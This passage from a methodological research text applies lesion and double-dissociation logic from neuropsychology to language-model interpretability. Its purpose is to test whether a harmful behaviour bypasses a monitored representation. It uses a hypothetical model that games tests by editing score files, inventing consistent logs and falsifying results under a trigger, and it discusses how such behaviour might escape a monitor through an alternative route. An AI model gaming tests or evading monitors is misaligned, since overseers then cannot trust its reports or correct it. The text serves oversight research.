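Matching the tasks for difficulty also helps, but equal scores before the lesion are not enough. Tasks A and B in the worked example both succeed at full capacity, yet B needs more than twice as much of it as A. Varying the difficulty within the surviving task works better. For sentiment, the easiest items could be plain complaints and the hardest ironic reviews that make sense only if the reader works out what the writer expected. If the lesion affects only the hardest items, the task probably uses the J-space, although those items might require an extra process.

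The answer format should be the same for both tasks. Most of the surviving tasks require a choice or a short extract, while several of the failing ones require a free-form answer. A researcher could make the two-hop questions multiple-choice and repeat the lesion. If the model then answered them correctly, the format would explain at least part of the original difference.

Accuracy can hide damage when a task is very easy. Suppose the log-probability of the correct answer exceeds that of its nearest rival by 6 on every item, and a lesion reduces this margin to 1. The model still gives the correct answers, so its accuracy remains 100 percent. Researchers can detect such damage by choosing items that the intact model sometimes gets wrong, or by recording the margin as well as the accuracy.

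Finally, the lesions being compared should disturb the model by similar amounts. Gurnee and colleagues matched their edits by size when they tested how the J-space affects the way Claude describes its stream of consciousness. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions from the first third of the J-space's working layers made the descriptions much more detached and mechanical. Other changes of the same size, at the same layers and positions, had little effect on the tone. But edits of equal size can still have very different effects on the output, since the later layers may barely use a random direction.

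### A lesion study that matched severity

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, matched lesions by their effect on the output. The study asked whether language models have separate mechanisms for reading and writing. In people, brain damage can abolish reading and spare writing, or do the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa removed one attention head, one attention layer or one MLP layer at a time from small open models, including GPT-2. (An MLP layer processes each token position separately.)

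The measure of severity was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P(w) is the probability the lesioned model gives to token w, Q(w) is the probability the intact model gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the lesion changes nothing. If the intact model gives two tokens 50 percent each and the lesioned model gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Because the divergence covers the whole distribution, it favours neither reading nor writing.

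Saldaña Ulloa scored comprehension and production from the same next-token probabilities. The comprehension score is the log-probability of the correct word minus that of a competing word, so it is positive if the correct word is more probable. The production score is the log-probability of the correct word minus that of the model's top choice, so it is zero if the correct word is the top choice and negative otherwise.

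The study then withdrew both measures it had built on these scores. One, a selectivity index, was meant to identify components whose removal damaged one ability more than the other. It put the two kinds of damage on a common scale and subtracted one from the other. But a few lesions damaged production far more than the rest did. In GPT-2, the largest production damage was more than a hundred times the median, and no standard rescaling made the two kinds of damage comparable.

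Suppose three lesions do 1, 2 and 1 units of damage to comprehension, and 1, 10 and 100 units to production. The differences are 0, 8 and 99, and the totals are 2, 12 and 101. Anyone who used the difference to find selective lesions would mostly find large ones. The three versions of the index that Saldaña Ulloa tried had this problem. Their correlations with total damage were between 0.88 and 0.97 in absolute value.

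Replacing each damage score with its rank removed the correlation, but it also confined the scaled difference between two ranks to the range −1 to 1. When Saldaña Ulloa shuffled the data to see how large a difference chance could produce across several hundred components, the largest was 0.96, so a component's real difference could barely exceed what chance produced.

The other withdrawn measure was the rank correlation between lesions' damage to comprehension and their damage to production, after matching for KL divergence. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.48 across the three models tested. Both scores contain the term a, so the correlation need not reflect a shared mechanism. If a lesion lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c alone, both scores fall by 2. Changes in a explained 96 percent of the variation in production damage and 57 percent of the variation in comprehension damage. When Saldaña Ulloa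 removed the shared term algebraically, the correlation fell to 0.13. Removing it by regression left a correlation indistinguishable from chance.

Matching severity did not prevent this error, because the problem was in the scores. The two tasks were also unequal by definition. To produce a one-token word, the model must score that word above every other token in the vocabulary, while comprehension only requires scoring it above one competitor. So no lesion could abolish comprehension and leave production intact on such an item. Before running a lesion test, a researcher should write out both scoring formulas and check that success on one task does not guarantee success on the other.

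The fourteen J-space tasks largely avoid the shared-term problem because they use different prompts with different answers. But their scores are on different scales. A 20 percent drop in a sonnet's quality score is not clearly equivalent to a 20 percent drop in trivia accuracy, so small differences between tasks mean little.

### Looking for the reverse effect

Chater and Ganis explain why a second intervention can help. If running demands more than walking from the same body, any injury that prevents walking will also prevent running, so a difference in demand cannot explain why someone can run but not walk. For the J-space, the equivalent would be an intervention that breaks sentiment classification but leaves two-hop reasoning intact. None of the three versions of the lesion did this.

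Gurnee and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment. They wrote sentences that implied a concept. For example, a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and removed the J-lens vector for "France" at different depths. They used 63 items on which the model did both tasks well with no vector removed.

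Removing the France vector from the early part of the J-space's working layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid the word. An equally large change to another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect on avoidance. Removing the France vector from the late layers made the model worse at naming France and slightly better at avoiding it.

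A single resource could produce both results, because both tasks use the same score, the probability of saying "France", which counts as success in naming and failure in avoidance. Anything that makes the model less likely to say "France" will appear to impair naming and improve avoidance. The early-layer result is more informative. Removing the concept's vector there made the model more likely to say the word, whereas removal would normally make it less likely. The model therefore seems to use the early representation to suppress the word. This is good evidence that the vector has different functions at different depths, but weaker evidence that naming and avoiding use separate mechanisms.

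### When a simple harmful act survives

Suppose a model can cheat on a test in two ways. It can simply type a better number into the score file, or it can type the number and also invent logs consistent with it. A researcher lesions M, and the rate of invented logs falls from 40 percent to 2 percent, while the rate of simple edits stays close to 60 percent. Both acts may still depend on M. Inventing consistent logs requires the model to keep track of more information, so it may fail first when M is damaged. The result therefore does not show that the simple edit bypasses M.

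The distinction affects what an overseer should do. If the simple edit relies on M only slightly, M may be weakly active whenever the model makes such an edit. A lower alarm threshold could then catch more of these edits, though it would also produce more false alarms. If the edit bypasses M, M plays no part in producing it, whatever the threshold, and the overseer needs to monitor something else as well.

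A behaviour that survives a lesion may still bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs automatically, without using the J-space. This seems most likely for simple, frequently repeated acts, which are also the most likely to survive a partial lesion because they need little from the J-space. The researcher cannot tell from survival alone whether an act bypasses the J-space or only needs a little of it.

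Stronger lesions could help show whether simple edits bypass M or only place a lighter demand on it. If the rate of simple edits fell from 58 percent to 40 and then 12 as the researcher removed more of M, while random lesions of the same size left it at 57, the edit would appear to depend on M. If the rate stayed at 58 percent after the researcher removed M from every layer the monitor reads, and a comparably easy task known to need M failed, lighter demand would no longer be a good explanation. Until then, the researcher should report only that the edit survived a lesion of a stated strength.

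## What a double dissociation adds

A second lesion with the opposite effect can rule out a resource artefact, but only if the researcher compares the right scores.

### Why one shared resource cannot produce a crossover

Suppose tasks A and B draw on a single resource, and having more of it never makes either task worse. Let A(r) and B(r) be the scores when an amount r is left. Lesion 1 leaves r₁ and lesion 2 leaves r₂. Suppose also that the model does better on task A after lesion 1 than after lesion 2.

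1. Since A(r₁) > A(r₂), and more of the resource never lowers A, r₁ must be larger than r₂.
2. Since r₁ is larger than r₂, and more of the resource never lowers B, B(r₁) must be at least as high as B(r₂).
3. Lesion 1 therefore cannot leave task B worse than lesion 2 does.

If performance on task A is better after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, but performance on task B is worse, the two tasks cannot both depend on a single resource alone. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a crossover. The proof holds whatever the shape of the curves relating performance on each task to the resource. It also requires no comparison between scores on A and scores on B, so it works even for tasks with incompatible scales, such as writing sonnets and answering trivia questions.

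The usual definition of a double dissociation is weaker, because it compares the two tasks with each other after each lesion. In 1988 Shallice described how a single resource could satisfy it. Suppose task A withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while task B declines steadily:

| Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no lesion) | 100% | 100% |
| 60% (lesion 1) | 95% | 60% |
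| 20% (lesion 2) | 5% | 20% |

Lesion 2 is a heavier version of lesion 1, and it leaves the model worse at both tasks. The model still does better on A than on B after lesion 1, and better on B than on A after lesion 2. The decline on both tasks shows up when each task's scores are compared across the two lesions, but not when the two tasks are compared after each lesion.

Davies explains that requiring the spared task to stay within the normal range does not fully solve the problem. If the normal range starts at 90, a score of 89 counts as impaired and a score of 91 as spared, even though the difference may be noise. On each task, the difference between the two lesions needs to be reliable.

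### Reversed association

The proof fails if a resource helps one task and hurts the other, because a single intervention applied at two strengths could then produce a crossover. For example, the tendency to say "France" helped when Claude had to name the country and hurt when Claude had to avoid naming it.

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988, which they called reversed association. It needs at least three conditions. Between one pair of conditions, the scores on both tasks must change in the same direction, and between another pair they must change in opposite directions. For example:

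| Condition | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 95% | 95% |
| Lesion 1 | 90% | 40% |
| Lesion 2 | 40% | 90% |

Lesion 1 lowers both scores compared with the undamaged model. Between lesion 1 and lesion 2, one score falls and the other rises. Changes in a single resource that helped both tasks could not move their scores in opposite directions, and changes in one that helped one task and hurt the other could not move them in the same direction, so neither kind of resource can explain all three rows.

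A perfectly clean double dissociation would fail this test. If lesion 1 left A at exactly 95 percent and lesion 2 left B at exactly 95 percent, no two conditions would show both scores changing in the same direction. A third lesion that impaired both tasks would provide such a pair.

The inference from a reversed association still depends on each task responding to the resource in only one direction. Davies describes a network built by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which a single parameter produced both halves of a double dissociation. The parameter multiplied the signals reaching the network's hidden units, the units between input and output. At low settings, the network handled new items better than exceptions to the rules it had learned, and at high settings it did the reverse. If performance on both tasks peaks at a middle setting, raising and lowering the parameter can produce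 even a reversed association. Adding a direction to a model's activations in one run and subtracting it in another could have the same effect, so a researcher should not count the two as separate lesions.

### Two tasks can share almost all of their machinery

A crossover rules out a single shared resource, but the tasks could still share two. Suppose task A needs 70 percent of module 1's capacity and 30 percent of module 2's, while task B needs 30 percent of module 1's and 70 percent of module 2's. A lesion that halves module 1's capacity stops A and spares B, and one that halves module 2's does the reverse, even though both tasks use both modules.

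In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) showed something similar in a network that learned to map written words to their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a second set, which looped back on itself, cleaned it up. Removing 20 percent of the first set severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 percent of the clean-up connections impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

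All the network's connections helped to process both concrete and abstract words. Davies explains that concrete words have more features of meaning, so training had made the clean-up stage pull more strongly towards them. Someone who saw only the deficits might have correctly inferred that the network had two distinct parts, but wrongly concluded that one was a module for concrete words and the other a module for abstract words.

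Two processes can show a double dissociation even when they share nearly all their machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite pattern. Together they form a double dissociation, but people do not have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. The two digestive processes differ only in some late chemical steps. Likewise, a blister on one part of the hand might stop an athlete from throwing the javelin but not from putting the shot, and a blister elsewhere might do the reverse, although both events use the whole arm.

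Another of Chater's examples involves backup routes. Someone who injures their right hand cannot write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with their left. Someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. Normally, both tasks use the legs and the right hand equally. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a substitute for a different part of the body. Similarly, a behaviour that normally runs through the monitored representation, M, could survive the loss of M and form half of a double dissociation.

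### Finding a double dissociation by searching for one

Small networks can produce double dissociations without any obvious division into modules. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. The task was to copy a string of eight 0s and 1s. If the first four digits were all the same, however, the network had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. The team then removed single units and connections:

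| Part removed | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

These results cross over within each task, so a single shared resource cannot explain them. But Bullinaria and Chater call the double dissociations "quite weak" and doubt that they would occur in much larger networks. Their network had only twice as many hidden units as the task required, so a single unit could have a large effect even if it had no identifiable function. When they rescaled all the weights together, the network lost the exceptions and kept the rule, never the reverse.

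They also tested networks with random weights, which had no abilities to lose. In 10,000 cases, a standard statistical test gave 85 dissociations a probability below 1 in 10,000, when about one was expected. On a different task, dissociations were much rarer than the test predicted. The number that occur by chance therefore depends on the task, so a researcher has to measure it.

Random damage can also produce a double dissociation if it is repeated enough times. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute such cases to the tails of a bell curve. Plunkett and Bandelow later trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 percent of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs stayed at 95 percent or more of their original score while irregular verbs fell to 50 percent or less, and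 one copy showed the reverse.

Davies estimates from these figures that about 1.3 in a million random pairs of copies would form a double dissociation. But anyone who searched all 13,720 copies for such a pair would have found one. A researcher who searches thousands of attention heads could also find a pair by chance, so they should report how many lesions they tried and test the chosen pair on new prompts.

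Failing to find a double dissociation is also weak evidence against separate modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units with two separate modules of 100 units each. A large random lesion would almost never damage one module and miss the other, so the modules could easily go unnoticed.

### Which architectures a set of deficits can distinguish

Glymour asked which diagrams of the mind we could tell apart with a complete record of patients. He made the generous assumptions that injuries remove modules or connections completely, that a task fails if any path it uses is broken, and that every possible combination of injuries eventually turns up.

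A system with two inputs and two outputs has four capacities, one for each pairing of an input with an output. In one diagram, each capacity has its own connection, so an injury could remove any combination of them. In another, all four capacities run through a central hub. If a patient still has two capacities that together use both inputs and both outputs, every part of the hub diagram must be intact, and the patient should have all four. A patient who has lost exactly one capacity still has such a pair, so the hub diagram must be wrong.

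Glymour's method is to pick the diagram that allows every deficit seen so far and as few others as possible. For this set of diagrams, the method eventually reaches the right one, although the scientist never knows for certain that it has. Some differences remain undetectable, such as replacing one module with two in a row, which does not change which deficits can occur.

The method fails when damage can be partial. A slightly damaged hub might lose only its most demanding capacity, which would look exactly like losing a separate connection. Glymour concludes that even simple cases seem hopeless unless the scientist already knows which capacities demand most from each module. Under partial damage, a double dissociation supports the claim that task A uses one module and task B uses a different one, but it does not show that A's module is unnecessary for B.

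This is a serious limitation for an overseer, because to claim that a behaviour bypasses M is to claim that it doesn't need M. In a model, however, a researcher can try to remove all of M at every layer the monitor reads, which comes closer to Glymour's original assumption of complete damage.

### Farah's challenge to locality

These arguments also assume that the undamaged parts of a system keep working as before. The psychologist Martha Farah called this the locality assumption and argued against it in 1994. One of her examples was patients who lose their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of man-made objects, which might suggest that the brain stores the two separately.

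Farah and James McClelland built a network that divided knowledge differently, into what things look like and what they do. Knowledge of living things was mostly visual, so damaging the visual part impaired it far more than knowledge of objects. The damage also impaired knowledge of what living things do. The part that stored this knowledge was intact, but it normally relied on support from the visual part.

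Plaut replied to Farah in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). As the title indicates, Plaut thought parallel distributed-processing networks challenge the idea of strict modules rather than the assumption that damage has local effects.

Locality fails in some language models, as the backup heads in GPT-2 show. But a researcher can enforce it by freezing the other components, then compare the results with and without freezing. If the researcher makes this comparison, Farah's objection is less of an obstacle for models than for patients.

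### The case for the inference

Davies and the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart defend the inference to the best explanation by arguing that all scientific evidence leaves other explanations open. Davies points out that critics write papers about what double dissociations fail to prove, but nobody writes papers arguing that reaction times don't mean much.

On this view, a critic of the modular account needs a rival theory that explains the particular deficits in question, and everything else known about the two tasks, at least as well. Showing that some network can produce a double dissociation without modules is not enough.

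Research on reading aloud shows how demanding this is. After brain damage, some people can read regular words and made-up words but mispronounce irregular ones, for example rhyming "pint" with "mint". Others can read real words but not made-up ones such as "slint". Coltheart explains both patterns by proposing two routes, one that looks up whole words and another that converts letters into sounds.

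Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged this in 1989 with a single network that learned to pronounce over 97 percent of its 2,897 training words, including irregular ones, but was worse than people at pronouncing made-up words. Later networks fixed that problem, but researchers in the same tradition relied on a second route, through word meanings, to explain both groups of patients. Both camps now explain the double dissociation with two routes, though they still disagree about what each route does.

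Davies also expresses the argument in terms of probability. If T₂ is a theory with two routes, T₁ is a theory with one, and DD is the double dissociation, then Bayes' theorem gives

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

Suppose a researcher thinks one route is five times as likely as two, and that a double dissociation is ten times as likely if there are two routes as if there is one. Finding a double dissociation changes the odds from 5 to 1 against two routes to 2 to 1 in favour. If one route could produce the same result almost as easily as two, the odds would barely change.

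In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosopher Edouard Machery defends dissociations, arguing that they are a more secure basis for inferring differences in mental processes than differences in brain activity are. The equivalent comparison for a language model is between lesioning its activations and reading them during two tasks.

This defence answers the complaint that double dissociations prove nothing. But it also means that the strength of a double dissociation as evidence depends on how well rival explanations account for the same result. In a test of whether a behaviour bypasses M, partial use of M and backup routes are both plausible rivals, so the experiment needs a result that would be unlikely under either.

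### Seeing and grasping: patient D.F.

A long dispute about vision shows how hard it can be to rule out such rival explanations. In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged areas at the back of a patient's brain that help people recognise shapes. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues reported in 1991 that the patient, known as D.F., could not say how a slot was tilted but could post a card through it. When she reached for a block, she opened her fingers to fit its width, although she could not show that width with her finger and thumb.

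People with optic ataxia, which is caused by damage to the parietal lobe, seem to show the opposite pattern. They can describe an object but reach for it inaccurately. Goodale and Milner argued that one visual pathway serves perception and another guides action. If they are right, D.F.'s case closely resembles a bypass, because visual information guided her hand even though she couldn't report it.

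Laure Pisella and colleagues objected in 2006 that researchers had not tested the two kinds of patient under the same conditions. Optic ataxia mainly affects reaching for objects in peripheral vision, whereas D.F. had shown her skill with objects she looked at directly. Constanze Hesse and colleagues later found that D.F. also had difficulty reaching for objects in her peripheral vision. If D.F. and patients with optic ataxia both reach poorly under matched conditions, the crossover on that task may disappear.

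Thomas Schenk raised a different objection in 2012. D.F. normally touched the block at the end of each reach, so she could have used touch to adjust her grip. When Schenk used a mirror to show her a block where there was nothing to touch, her grip no longer matched its width. Robert Whitwell and colleagues then put a real block behind the mirror and kept its width the same while the width of the block she saw varied. Her grip matched the block she saw, so she could not have been learning its width by touch. She may still have needed to touch something for her reaching to work normally.

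The evidence suggests that some visual control of grasping does not depend on the areas D.F. lost. The evidence for two fully separate systems is weaker, partly because her injury extended beyond those areas.

Both objections apply to language models. The prompts, token positions and answer formats should be the same under both lesions, because differences could create a false crossover. A behaviour may also survive because the model gets the information from elsewhere in the text. For example, when Claude continued a Spanish passage, it could have used the passage's tokens, which the researchers had left unedited.

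### Double dissociations in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) reports the broadest test in language models so far. The study covered 46 tasks and six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, nine tested physical reasoning, and nine tested social reasoning.

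Each task used pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the MLP layers, the researchers multiplied how much its activation differed between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that activation. This product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the answer. They then took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task and, while the model solved a problem from a different task, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other problem in that pair.

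| Neurons edited | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.46 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Within each task, editing that task's own neurons also did more damage than editing neurons from other domains. Language tasks lost 20.4 points when the researchers edited language neurons, but only 0.38 when they edited neurons from other domains. Formal reasoning tasks lost 32.0 points when they edited formal reasoning neurons and 1.9 when they edited the others. The pattern held in all six models, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. In GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, language was separate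 from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This suggests that the division reflects what a model can do and not just how the prompts are worded.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct what would happen to a rubber band left in a hot car. When they set the top 5 percent of language neurons to zero, the answer had correct physics but faulty grammar. When they did the same to the physical reasoning neurons, the grammar was fine but the physics was wrong.

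The study's main intervention swaps neuron values between prompts, although Han and colleagues call it an ablation. This limits what we can conclude from the tasks that survive it. Suppose a language neuron helps the model recognise that "86 + 15" is a sum. It will probably have much the same value for "86 + 16", so swapping the two values changes almost nothing. Arithmetic would then survive the edit even if it needed that neuron.

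Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on the others, so the lesion was still selective. But the swap had lowered the same model's scores on language tasks by 19.6 points. Performance fell far less when these neurons carried no information than when they carried the wrong information, which suggests that much of the model's language ability does not depend on them.

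Larger edits were also less selective. In the same model, swapping the top 0.1 percent of neurons lowered scores by an average of 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points across domains. Swapping the top 5 percent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

The study is therefore good evidence that the neurons with the most influence on grammar are mostly different from those with the most influence on reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that language and reasoning follow separate routes. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers interpret the problem and pass the result to the reasoning neurons. If so, reasoning would depend on language processing even though the two dissociate.

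In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to give models particular types of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They found components linked to Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and to Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. Lesioning those components produced more systematic, aphasia-like problems than random lesions of the same size did. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but it does not show that each lesion would cause the same type of problem on new prompts.

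*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to check a double dissociation on prompts that weren't used to choose the lesions. The researchers asked 11 models for the story of Cinderella or instructions for making a sandwich, and removed attention heads until a classifier labelled the answer as Broca-like or Wernicke-like aphasia. For the same model and prompt, the two lesions shared a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller one. On other prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language, but only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended type of aphasia, so lesions that had looked selective on the original prompts now looked like general damage.

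### The two lesions a bypass claim needs

To support a claim of bypass, a researcher should separately lesion M and the proposed alternative route, R. Removing M should leave the behaviour intact. Removing R should stop the behaviour but spare a control task that earlier tests have shown to need M.

Take the model that falsifies test results in 60 percent of runs with the trigger and 10 percent without it. The control task could be two-hop questions, if M is the J-space. Clear evidence of bypass might look like this:

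| Lesion | Falsifies results, with trigger | Answers two-hop questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% |
| M removed | 58% | 5% |
| R removed | 11% | 93% |

Performance on two-hop questions collapses when M is lesioned, which shows that the lesion was strong enough to have an effect. Removing R brings falsification almost down to its no-trigger rate, which shows that falsification normally depends on R. The model can still answer two-hop questions without R, so removing R has not simply damaged the whole model.

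The second lesion also distinguishes a bypass from a backup route. Assuming the lesions are complete and hit only their targets, there are four simple possibilities:

| How the behaviour works | M removed | R removed |
|---|---|---|
| It needs R and not M | Continues | Stops |
| It needs M and not R | Stops | Continues |
| Either M or R is enough | Continues | Continues |
| It needs both M and R | Stops | Stops |

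If the model normally used M and used R only when M was missing, removing R alone would leave the behaviour intact. A researcher who removed only M could not tell this case from a true bypass. Real results will often fall between the two. For example, if removing M lowered falsification to 45 percent and removing R lowered it to 25 percent, neither route would account for the whole effect.

Glymour's objection still applies if some of M remains, because falsification might need only a little of it. The researcher should strengthen the lesion of M in steps and check that the rate of falsification stays the same. They should also fit a new probe to R. If the probe can read the monitored concept there, the model has a second copy of it, and a monitor that read both places might catch the behaviour.

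Two-hop questions are not a sufficient control for the lesion of R. Removing R might stop falsification simply because the model can no longer edit files. The second control should therefore be a task as similar to falsification as possible, such as entering the true test results in the same file. If the model can still do that, the lesion has affected something more specific to falsification than file editing.

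Finding R is usually the hardest part. If the researcher finds candidates by searching with M removed, they must then restore M and lesion R alone on new prompts, because components that matter only when M is missing are backups.

Existing experiments contain parts of this design. In the arithmetic study of Llama-3.1-8B, the behaviour followed swaps outside the J-space but not swaps inside it. The study had no control task with the opposite pattern. In the language experiment on Claude, naming the language is such a control. To complete the double dissociation, researchers would need to find the representation that keeps Claude writing in Spanish and show that changing it alters the continuation but not the language Claude names.

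## Controls, sample sizes and null results

A bypass claim rests on a null result, in which a researcher removes the monitored representation, M, and detects no change in the behaviour. In the example above, the model falsified test results in 60 percent of runs before the lesion and 58 percent after it. The lesion may have had no effect, a small effect, or a larger one that the researcher missed because there were too few runs.

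### Showing that the lesion could have had an effect

A positive control, such as the two-hop questions that Gurnee and colleagues used, shows that the lesion was strong enough to disrupt M. It should use the same layers, token positions and strength as the main test, and a similar number of runs. If a researcher does 1,000 runs of the control task and 20 of the falsification task, the control shows that the lesion disrupts M, but not that 20 runs were enough to detect an effect on falsification.

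A null result is harder to interpret when its positive control uses a different intervention. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied how training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Removing a few directions linked to a reckless persona from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same directions from the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights, had no effect (26.6 percent against 26.7). The first result makes it unlikely that the second intervention failed because the directions were poorly chosen. But it does not show that editing the gradient in this way could have changed any behaviour, which would require a case in which it did.

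A weaker check than a positive control is whether the intervention changed the output at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from all 80 layers of a model. An unwanted type of response stayed about as common, at 19 of 50 responses compared with 21 before. The wording of 42 of the 50 responses changed, so the intervention did affect the output. A positive control would show that the intervention disrupted M, which this check can't establish.

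### Random changes of the same size

The model might fail the control task because any large change to its activations would make it fail. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore examines how much of an intervention's effect would result from any change of the same size at the same place.

Removing one random direction is not a fair comparison with removing M. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) dealt with this by weakening the removal of its emotion directions until it changed the activations no more than the random removal did. For a bypass test, that would leave some of M in place. It is better to keep the full lesion and enlarge the random change:

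h′ = h + ‖Δ‖ r

Here Δ is the lesion's change to the activation, ‖Δ‖ is the length of that change, and r is a random unit vector. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales its random controls this way.

The number of random directions matters too. If M were no different from a random direction, the probability that its lesion would harm the control task more than any of k random changes would be 1/(k + 1), which is 50 percent for one random direction, 5 percent for 19 and 0.5 percent for 200. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) drew 200 directions with each of three random seeds and kept all of them, whatever their effect. The study asked models to report where in a prompt the researchers had injected a concept. When the researchers injected random directions instead, Gemma located the injection in 0 percent of trials, Qwen in 0.84 percent and Llama in 6.71 percent.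 *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) based its random control on a single generation run, which gives little idea of how much the control's results vary.

Random directions are also a weak control. In the experiment on Claude's descriptions of experience, Gurnee and colleagues added controls using directions from sparse autoencoders and from the model's activations on unrelated text. In one version, they first removed the J-space part of those activations.

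### Choosing a margin in advance

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out. As with full mediation, the researcher must therefore decide in advance how large an effect they would tolerate. An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the effect is at least that large and tries to reject it. If Δ is now the true change in the behaviour and δ is the margin, the hypotheses are

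H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ  against  H₁: |Δ| < δ

The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range from −δ to δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that running both tests at the 5 percent level is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies within that range.

Suppose the researcher chose a margin of 5 percentage points and observed a fall from 60 to 58 percent. If all the runs are independent, the conclusion depends on how many there were:

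| Runs in each condition | 95% interval for the change | 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −8.8 to 4.8 | −7.7 to 3.7 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | −5.0 to 1.0 | −4.6 to 0.6 | Any effect is smaller than the margin |
| 20,000 | −3.0 to −1.0 | −2.8 to −1.2 | There is an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant effect in the first two rows, although only the second supports a claim of bypass. It would find a significant effect in the third row, which has the strongest evidence that M hardly matters. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used equivalence tests because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant.

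That study avoided an arbitrary choice of margin by reporting the smallest one its data could support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out effects above a certain size but don't show that smaller effects are negligible. It treats one replication, with a bound of ±0.427, as inconclusive. It also reports the smallest effect each test had an 80 percent chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the example, with 400 runs per condition, that is almost 10 points.

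The margin should depend on the purpose of the test. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used a margin of ±0.03 to compare two kinds of probe, twice a tolerance derived from its best three layers. That margin is explicit and reproducible, but an overseer would want one based on the amount of dependence on M that would change the monitoring plan.

### Testing the difference between tasks

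Researchers often report a dissociation when a lesion has a statistically significant effect on task A but not on task B. Suppose the score on A falls by 10 points and the score on B by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The fall in A is significant (p = 0.01) and the fall in B is not (p = 0.13). But the falls differ by only 4 points, and if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7. The p-value for the difference is 0.48, so there is no good evidence that the lesion affected the tasks differently.

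Neuropsychologists face the same problem with individual patients. By the conventional criteria, a patient has a classical dissociation if they are impaired on one task and within the normal range on another, and a strong dissociation if they are impaired on both but much more on one. In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite simulated patients with equal deficits on two tasks and found that these criteria often misclassified them as having a strong dissociation. They had proposed in 2005 that the difference between the patient's two standardised scores must also be unusual compared with the differences found in healthy people.

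The following invented scores show how the criteria disagree. Each score is measured in standard deviations from the healthy average, and a score below −1.64 counts as impaired. If the two tasks correlate at 0.6 in healthy people, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.6) = 0.89, so a difference of more than about 1.75 is unusual.

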